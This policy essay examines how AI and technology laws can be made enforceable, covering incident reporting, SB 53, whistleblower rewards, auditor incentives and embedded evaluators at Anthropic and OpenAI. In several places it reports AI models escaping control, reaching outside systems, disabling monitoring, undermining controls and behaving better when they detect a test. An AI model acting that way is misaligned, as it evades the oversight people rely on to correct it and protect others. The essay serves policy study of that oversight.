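### Making exempt companies explain themselves

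Even with a clear threshold, the authority has to find the companies above it. A law can make them come forward by requiring every company in a broad, easily identified group either to register or to declare in writing why it is exempt. A company that does neither breaks the law, which removes the problem of null compliance, where the authority cannot tell whether a silent company is exempt or violating the rules. A false declaration is also a violation, and the signed document is evidence of it.

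Suppose New York City required employers above a certain size to file one page a year stating whether they used software to score applicants and, if they did so without an audit, why. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could compare the filings with tax records, write to the employers that had filed nothing, and inspect a sample of those that claimed an exemption.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act's high-risk rules, which have been postponed, cover listed areas such as education. Once they apply, a supplier that considers its system exempt despite belonging to one of these areas must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the national authority on request.

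Most of the cost falls on companies that have done nothing wrong. If 50,000 employers each spent half an hour a year on the city's form, at $60 an hour, it would cost them $1.5 million a year in total, even if only a few thousand used such software. Lawyers would also soon circulate a standard paragraph explaining why their clients were exempt, so the department would have to test some of these claims.

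### One official place to publish

The Cornell students who looked for New York employers' audits spent up to 195 hours in total and still couldn't be sure they had found everything. With a single official repository, the same search would take minutes. The repository could also date each filing and keep old versions, which some employers overwrote.

The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings for SB 53. But the law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks on their own websites and largely lets them choose the format. The Midas Project therefore had to search OpenAI's documents for the risk ratings the company had promised. If OpenAI had filled out a state form with a box for each of the four risk areas, anyone could have seen the empty boxes on the day of release.

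New York already has a registration portal for large developers. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The three states could agree on a single form so that developers don't have to fill in a separate one for each state.

A public repository can expose information that should stay secret. A detailed account of how a company guards its model would help someone steal it, and companies may be more candid about an incident if competitors can't read the report. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law, which protects this information but also prevents outsiders from checking it. Publishing companies' documents in a repository also doesn't make them accurate.

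### Reporting events as well as disasters

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, which is the main reason the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. When reporting depends on a condition such as injury, the authority has another fact to prove, and the developer is the first to decide whether the condition applies. A law could instead list events, such as a model reaching an outside computer without permission or disabling the software monitoring it. The developer's logs would usually show whether the event had happened, and nobody would have to estimate the harm before reporting it.

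Reporting deadlines can still depend on how severe an incident is. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents but only 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes similar tiers in the EU's code of practice.

Legislators who leave vague what triggers an obligation may wait years for someone to define it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents companies had to report still had no settled definition.

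Requiring a report after each event produces many more reports. If five developers each reported 80 events a year, roughly the number of losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 400 reports. At 20 minutes per report, one person could read them all in about 133 hours. Investigating every event for 100 hours would take 40,000 hours. Developers could therefore begin with a short notice in a fixed format and send a full report only if the office asked for one.

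Developers can also avoid reporting events by not looking for them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors thoroughly creates evidence against itself. A reporting duty triggered by an event works only if developers must also keep logs, and it will probably work better if they face smaller penalties for events they report promptly.

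### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

An authority normally has to prove that a company broke the rules. A legislature can reverse this by making the developer show, before release, that its model meets the requirements. If the evidence is missing or unconvincing, the model stays off the market, and the authority doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. The developer already has the test results, so it can provide them more easily than an investigator can obtain them.

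A rule can require organisations to prove compliance without requiring them to get permission before release. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies, so poor records count against it. Licensing is much stricter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems.

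California may move in this direction. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to companies, and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Testing throughout matters because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, so a check just before release would have come too late.

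Shifting the burden of proof moves work to the developer, but someone still has to read the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposal for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only as long as the center kept up. If, for example, it could evaluate 20 models a year and developers submitted 30, ten would be released unchecked. If the law instead made developers wait for a decision, ten models would be delayed, including harmless ones, and small companies would be least able to survive the delay.

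### Precise rules and outcome standards

A legislature can set an outcome, such as "the system must not discriminate", and let companies decide how to achieve it, instead of prescribing documents and procedures. In theory, the reason for a failure then doesn't matter. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the excuse.

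Outcome standards work less well for rare disasters. If a law required developers only to avoid a catastrophe, officials would have no case until one happened. A rule that requires a safety test lets officials act earlier, and they can check whether a developer ran the test without judging how good the test was.

Guidance and enforcement policies can also soften an outcome duty that looks absolute. Suppose a bank must never disclose a customer's data without a legal basis, and its AI agent does so once. The bank has broken the rule as written. But if it followed the regulator's published guidance on access controls and monitoring, the regulator's enforcement policy suggests that it will only have to prevent a repeat. Officials also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, because even the best controls can only reduce risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty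 becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

An investigator who could have stopped at the disclosure now has to find out whether the bank followed the guidance, which is much of the work that the outcome wording seemed to avoid. Some leniency is sensible, since a company that did everything its regulator recommended should not face ruin over one mistake. But a legislature that wants to keep cases simple should specify which excuses count. It could let good precautions reduce a fine without cancelling it.

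A duty of "reasonable care" is harder still to apply to AI. Judges decide what was reasonable partly by imagining themselves in the other person's position, which they can't do with software. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. People who do the same job could then give evidence. This could work for an agent that handles insurance claims, but it would help a court less with a model that makes a thousand hacking attempts at once, because no human does that job.

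### Coverage, detail and triage under SB 53

California still has to make many of these choices for SB 53. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice by Singer and colleagues on putting that approach into practice. They expect three early decisions to shape California's management of AI risk for years: which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents by urgency. They recommend that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the system for evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

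One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

Narrow coverage lets a small office get to know every developer it supervises. But in SB 53's findings, the California Legislature warned that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks in the future. One compromise would keep the full duties for the largest developers and require only a short registration from the next largest, so the state at least knows who they are.

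How detailed a framework is affects whether anyone can prove that a developer breached it. SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, as ARI pointed out, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach. OpenAI's promise of four risk ratings was specific enough for a small non-profit to check, which a promise to "manage risks responsibly" would not have been.

A very detailed template would suit some companies badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The state could let developers choose their methods but require every framework to name, for each risk, the test, the result that would stop a release and the person who decides.

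The office might triage reports by acting the same day if a model is still out of control, asking for more details if a model reached someone else's system, and keeping the rest to look for patterns. Ten minor escapes caused by the same fault may deserve more attention than one dramatic incident that the developer has already fixed.

### Rewriting "use appropriate safeguards"

Suppose a state law requires developers to "use appropriate safeguards when testing the hacking abilities of a model". A redraft could read:

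> A registered developer shall file a containment plan with the Office of Emergency Services at least seven days before it tests a model's hacking abilities. The plan shall list every outside system the model can reach and name the person who can stop the test. A developer that begins a test without filing a plan on time shall pay $50,000 for each day of testing.

The redraft names a document, a deadline, a recipient and a penalty. It also changes what the authority has to prove.

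| Original duty | Redrafted duty |
|---|---|
| The law covers the developer | The law covers the developer |
| The developer tested a model's hacking abilities | The developer tested a model's hacking abilities |
| Which safeguards it used | When the test began |
| How dangerous the model was at the time | The office had no plan seven days earlier |
| Which safeguards that danger required | |
| The safeguards fell short | |

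The redraft only reduces the number of facts the state must prove from six to four, but those four are much easier to prove. Under the original wording, the state would need experts on the danger and the right safeguards, and the developer could hire better-paid ones. Under the redraft, the register establishes who is covered, and the office's own records show whether a plan arrived. Investigators have to establish only that the test took place and when. A test that ran for 100 days without a plan would cost the developer $5 million.

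The office might never hear about a secret test, though. Developers already have to publish a report summarising a model's capabilities before releasing it, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law could require that report to include the dates of all hacking tests. This requirement would still miss tests of models that a developer never releases, so the office would also depend on employees to report those.

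A developer could also file a poor plan on time. The law would therefore also have to require the developer to follow its plan, and investigators could use the test logs to check whether it did. Another clause could require a report within 72 hours if a model reached any system not on the list. That clause would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack even though nobody was hurt.

### Scoring enforceability on paper

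Legislators can check a draft against published criteria. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) judge enforceability by whether companies can technically meet the requirements and whether the policy provides for monitoring, specifies penalties, and has legal force. An evaluator scores each criterion from 1 to 5. The redrafted duty would score higher than the original on monitoring and penalties.

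Prabhakar and colleagues check whether a policy provides for money, staff, expertise and technology, rather than measuring an agency's actual resources. To get the top mark for an oversight body's resources, a policy has to guarantee substantial long-term funding and include plans to recruit, train and keep staff. A policy could earn that mark even if the government then failed to fill the posts.

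The researchers' scores for legal force do not estimate enforcement success. South Korea's AI Basic Act would score 5 out of 5, the same as the EU AI Act, although the Korean ministry is not yet fining companies. Whether a law is enforceable in practice also depends on how many investigators the authority has and how long a case takes them.

### Ageing rules, evasion and paperwork

Precise rules can go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate the largest training runs grow 16-fold in two years, so a computing threshold that first covered only frontier models would soon cover many ordinary ones. The threshold may also miss some powerful models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds don't count the computing a trained model uses to work out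 an answer, even though more of it can make a smaller model as capable as a frontier one.

Definitions of products and services also become outdated. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users generate or share on a service. Reed and colleagues report that the regulator, Ofcom, could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of illegal AI images on its platform, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. Legislators wrote the EU AI Act before AI agents were widely used, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that its performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, are poorly suited to agents.

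A law can include a way to update its own definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature has to pass them. The earlier method would have been faster, but it would have let the office that sues developers decide which ones it could sue. A law can also set several thresholds and cover a developer that meets any of them, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for dangerous systems with narrow abilities. The wording of a vague standard stays current longer, but companies may not know what "appropriate" means for a new technology until a court decides.

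A precise threshold also shows developers how to stay below it. A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under SB 53's threshold, and then improve it by other means. The law addresses part of this problem by counting the computing used in later fine-tuning and by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold if the model is similarly capable. This takes more work, but only for the few models that seem to warrant it. Vague definitions such as Local Law 144's also invite evasion, which is harder to detect.

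The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. Reed and colleagues argue that the AI Act's detailed procedures tend to turn compliance into box-ticking, which improves safety only if legislators chose the right procedures in advance. If the authority checks only the documents, a developer with careless engineers and excellent compliance staff will look better than a careful competitor that files late.

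Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring documents to contain testable facts. An engineer can check a list of a model's outside connections, but not a promise to take containment seriously. Documents can also reveal that nobody is in charge. When Ofcom reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the Online Safety Act, it found that many providers had left out important governance information and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

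An authority that spends 30 hours on a filing case instead of 600 can use some of the time it saves to test whether the plans work. But, as Stigler complained, it may prefer to bring more filing cases because they are easy to win and improve its statistics. A legislature could require the authority to test randomly chosen plans every year. It could also keep the general duty to use appropriate safeguards alongside the precise one, to cover the rare developer that files every document on time but is still reckless.

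## Adding enforcers, funding and outside inspectors

Better drafting makes each case cheaper to bring, but somebody still has to bring it. If only one authority may enforce a rule, and it has no staff to spare or has been ordered not to pursue a violation, companies can ignore even a well-drafted duty. Legislators can make a rule less dependent on that authority by letting others bring cases or by arranging inspections that are paid for outside its budget.

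### Letting injured people sue

Illinois has tried private enforcement of a technology law on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprints or face scans. If a company doesn't, that person can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, plus lawyers' fees. Taxpayers pay for little except the courts, because plaintiffs' lawyers usually advance the costs and take a share of what they win.

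Hardly anyone sued in the first few years. Then, in 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her son's thumbprint for a season pass, without having to show any further harm to him. Plaintiffs have since filed well over a thousand cases, many of them against employers whose staff clock in with a fingerprint. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognised faces in photographs. In 2021 it shut the system down and promised to delete more than a billion people's face templates. The lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons, but private plaintiffs were able to bring it without relying on an agency's funding or priorities.

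The potential damages then grew out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the same court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan was a separate violation. At the lowest rate, a worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could claim $500,000. White Castle estimated that it might owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind, which would cut the total for 9,500 workers to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. Federal judges at first disagreed about whether the limit applied to lawsuits already filed.

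Excessive litigation is therefore a danger, but Illinois reduced that danger without abolishing the right to sue. The legislature could have avoided much of the trouble by stating in 2008 what counted as one violation. A statute can also let a judge reduce damages for a harmless mistake, or give a company a short time to correct a missing notice before anyone can sue.

Private lawsuits would work better for hiring software than for frontier AI. If New York City's hiring law let each applicant claim $500, an employer that screened 2,000 people without an audit could owe $1 million, compared with the city's $375 penalty for a first violation. Once a suit began, the applicants' lawyers could also demand internal records. But applicants, unlike workers who scan a finger, would have to be told about the software before they could use the right to sue. Employers can also use arbitration clauses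 to keep many workers out of court.

When a frontier developer skips a safety test, there is usually no injured person who could sue. A legislature could let anyone sue over a missing document, but advocacy groups and competitors would then decide which developers to pursue, and a federal court would probably dismiss a suit by a plaintiff who had suffered no harm.

### Protecting and paying insiders

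An engineer who saw a developer skip a required test can supply evidence that an inspector might never find. SB 53 protects safety employees from retaliation, which makes reporting less risky but not attractive. In a 2010 article on 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

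Some American laws reward whistleblowers with money. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare because the government is a large customer. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

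Whistleblower rewards would work badly with SB 53's low penalties. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's threshold, a single $1 million penalty would earn the whistleblower nothing. Three such penalties would earn between $300,000 and $900,000, which is less than a year's pay for many engineers at leading AI companies. They may also own shares that would lose value if the report damaged the company. A 10% reward from a €600 million fine under the AI Act would be €60 million, but the EU offers no such rewards.

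Large rewards would also attract weak claims from people hoping to get lucky, and an agency would need staff to sort through them. An informant also can't do much if the only authority that receives the report doesn't want to act. The False Claims Act partly solves this by letting the whistleblower pursue the case when the Justice Department declines to join, though the department can still ask a judge to dismiss it.

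### More than one public authority

A legislature can let several authorities enforce the same rule. State attorneys general can sue under the main federal consumer finance law after notifying the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the law still had public enforcers after the bureau retreated in 2025. In California, the state Attorney General and some city attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. San Francisco's city attorney did so in 2024 against the operators of websites that made fake nude images, and several of the sites went offline.

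If three authorities each have a 10% chance of pursuing a violation and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 27%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent because they respond to the same news, so the gain is smaller. Each may also leave a difficult case to the others, and taxpayers pay for three sets of specialists. Overlap helps most when the authorities answer to different voters, because an order from federal officials does not bind a prosecutor in Sacramento.

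Companies object that overlapping enforcers will produce inconsistent rulings. If a judge in California finds a developer's test environment adequate and one in New York finds a similar one inadequate, the developer can obey both by meeting the stricter standard. The conflict is serious when one authority requires something that another forbids, such as publishing a security detail. A legislature can reduce the conflict by writing one definition for all enforcers, requiring them to notify each other before they sue, and deducting any penalty already paid for the same conduct. A single enforcer wouldn't guarantee consistency either, since the Federal Trade Commission reversed its decision on Rytr within a year.

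### Charging the companies for their supervision

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervising them. The Commission estimates its costs and divides them mainly according to each service's number of users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. The first round of fees raised about €45 million. Because the companies provide this funding, it doesn't have to compete with other public spending.

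Under that formula, a platform without profits pays nothing, however many users it has. If the formula were copied for AI, a frontier developer that reported a loss would pay nothing, even while spending billions on chips and training a dangerous model. A fee based on revenue or on the computing power used in training would avoid this. Adding 124 people to the AI Office's evaluation unit would cost roughly $15 million a year in salaries, or $1.5 million each if ten developers split it equally.

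Fee rules also have to hold up in court. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to establish the calculation method. The judges left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

An agency funded by fees may become reluctant to offend the companies that pay them, especially if there are only five. Setting the fee by formula, and giving the companies no say in how the agency spends it, reduces their influence. But even a fully funded agency may have superiors who don't want it to bring cases.

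### Why pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful

An authority can manage with fewer staff by making companies hire outside auditors, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also ran the inspection experiment. Their 2013 article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covers 473 industrial plants over two years.

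Under the ordinary system, each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent engineers sent by the researchers repeated the measurements and found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for about half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work. Engineers returned to some plants without warning to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

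Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had reason to, because the regulator was most likely to punish extreme violations and could now see them.

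Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not say how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller benefit. Pollution also has a numerical limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether an AI company has adequately controlled a model.

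### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside researchers used to test AI models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this was too late to catch the danger behind the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can examine training, internal use and the controls around a model.

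On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that had examined OpenAI's attack. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

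These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's earlier work for Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could draw only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

Deeper access for outside evaluators produced stronger findings but less public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories. METR could disclose this and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

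A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4 the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore had to trust METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

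SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

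METR's funding gives it some protection. Donations pay for most of its work, and it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free model access. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A fully captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published that, but one disagreement doesn't show what METR would do if a finding put its access at risk.

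Anthropic also pays an evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat results suggest that Anthropic is right, because Accenture could lose an important client.

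### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. The agreements the company announced on November 16 are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The non-profit Transluce has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected internal tests. Transluce says this is not employee-level access. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, and can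 say publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

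Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a restriction that lets Apollo publish what the team learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning. If no document records the warning and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

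In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

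Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check the company.

The arrangements still differ from the Gujarat reform on most of the points that seem to have made auditors truthful.

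| | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can check the inspector's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but it rarely did |
| Gujarat, experimental audits | A lottery | A central pool | Engineers who repeated some measurements |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Outsiders, without the redacted evidence |
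| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture's agreement | Anthropic and Accenture | No settled reporting standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | Transluce, except for computing | The board's safety committee, which gets the full report |

### What a legal mandate would change

Anthropic and OpenAI could end these arrangements, and a developer with more to hide does not have to start one. A statute could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, penalise companies that withhold documents from evaluators or mislead them, and let employees speak to evaluators without permission.

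A mandate could require evaluators to send their full report to a regulator with a duty of secrecy, even if the public version is redacted. The regulator could then act on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic reasonably worries that METR's evidence would help competitors, but that is only a reason to withhold it from the public.

Compulsory audits can leave the conflict of interest in place. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have an independent audit every year, but the platforms hire the auditor themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that, as one safeguard, the law bars the same auditor from serving for more than ten years in a row. It also points out that financial auditors have their own supervisors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. An AI law closer to the Gujarat model would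 collect a fee from each developer, let an authority assign the evaluators, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of their tests.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can do the work, and METR already works with both companies. Moving evaluators from one developer to a competitor could also spread trade secrets. Long waiting periods between assignments would reduce that risk but leave even fewer evaluators available.

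Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing has come too early, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. An evaluator can check whether a developer ran the test it promised, but not yet whether passing that test means the model is safe. A mandate should therefore begin with facts such as which tests were run, which incidents occurred and who approved a release. If it required a certificate of safety now, evaluators would have to issue opinions they couldn't properly support, and companies would advertise those opinions.

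### Software that reads filings and tests systems

Software could make a small agency much more productive. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 declarations a year and 1% are false. A program flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones. Officials would get 2,925 flagged declarations, of which 450, or about 15%, would be false. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 1,460 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, compared with 25,000 hours to read all 50,000.

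Agencies could also test AI systems automatically. Suppose an agency sends a hiring tool 2,000 pairs of invented CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the tool prefers the man in 1,100 pairs, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests. Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a trial, because the agency presumes that the tool treats the groups equally and must produce enough evidence to overturn that presumption. The agency only needs to be able to submit questions and see answers, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum access for any audit. But the results can't show why the developer built the tool that way, and a more capable model may detect the test and behave better than usual.

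Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose a more ambitious "Inspector", a program that would continuously compare an AI system with the rules. They intend it mainly for companies, which could correct violations before anyone was hurt, but a regulator could run one too. It would need complete, current and verified information about the system, and the problem of verifying data from untrusted suppliers without direct access to the data is still unsolved. If a developer left an incident out of its logs, the program would be no better than a human reader at detecting the omission.

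If these difficulties disappeared, an agency might be able to find nearly every violation. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects superhuman enforcement capacity both to strengthen and to undermine legal institutions. If software reported every late form, a small company could be fined more times in a month than it used to risk in ten years, and officials would have less room to forgive an honest mistake.

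Penalties would have to fall as detection improved. In the earlier example based on Stigler's formula, the right fine would fall from $12.5 million to $2.5 million if the authority caught every violator at the same cost per violation. A legislature can also write leniency into the rule, such as a warning for every company's first late filing. That would be fairer than informal leniency, which tends to favour companies whose lawyers know the officials. But no list of exceptions can cover every situation, so a person should still decide whether to impose a serious penalty.

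### Missing staff or missing will

The remedies differ most in what they can do when an authority has the capacity to act but doesn't want to.

| Remedy | If the authority lacks capacity | If the authority won't act |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits | Lawyers and plaintiffs pay for the cases | Plaintiffs can go ahead without it |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Evidence becomes cheaper | Little help, unless whistleblowers can sue or go to another authority |
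| Several public enforcers | They can share the work | Another can act, if it has different superiors |
| Fees on companies | The budget grows | Little help, though hostile budget cuts become harder |
| Embedded evaluators | Specialists do much of the investigation | Some help, if they can publish or report elsewhere |
| AI tools | Each official can check more | No help |

Fees and shared software would be a sensible start for the EU's national authorities, which mainly need money and specialists. But neither would revive the disparate-impact cases that US federal agencies have dropped. Giving applicants and state authorities better access to evidence would help those cases more than giving federal agencies better software.

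Rules are hardest to enforce against frontier developers, because their most dangerous violations may have no identifiable victim and leave no trace outside the company. Evaluators embedded in the company could supply the evidence, and a second authority could act on it if the first refused to. For example, California and New York could require the same evaluators to send their full report to both attorneys general, so a developer would have to persuade two elected prosecutors to ignore it.

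A government that dislikes a rule can also undo these arrangements. Congress could override the state laws, and a legislature could abolish the right to sue. But both would have to pass a statute publicly, while an agency's superiors can stop its cases with a memo.
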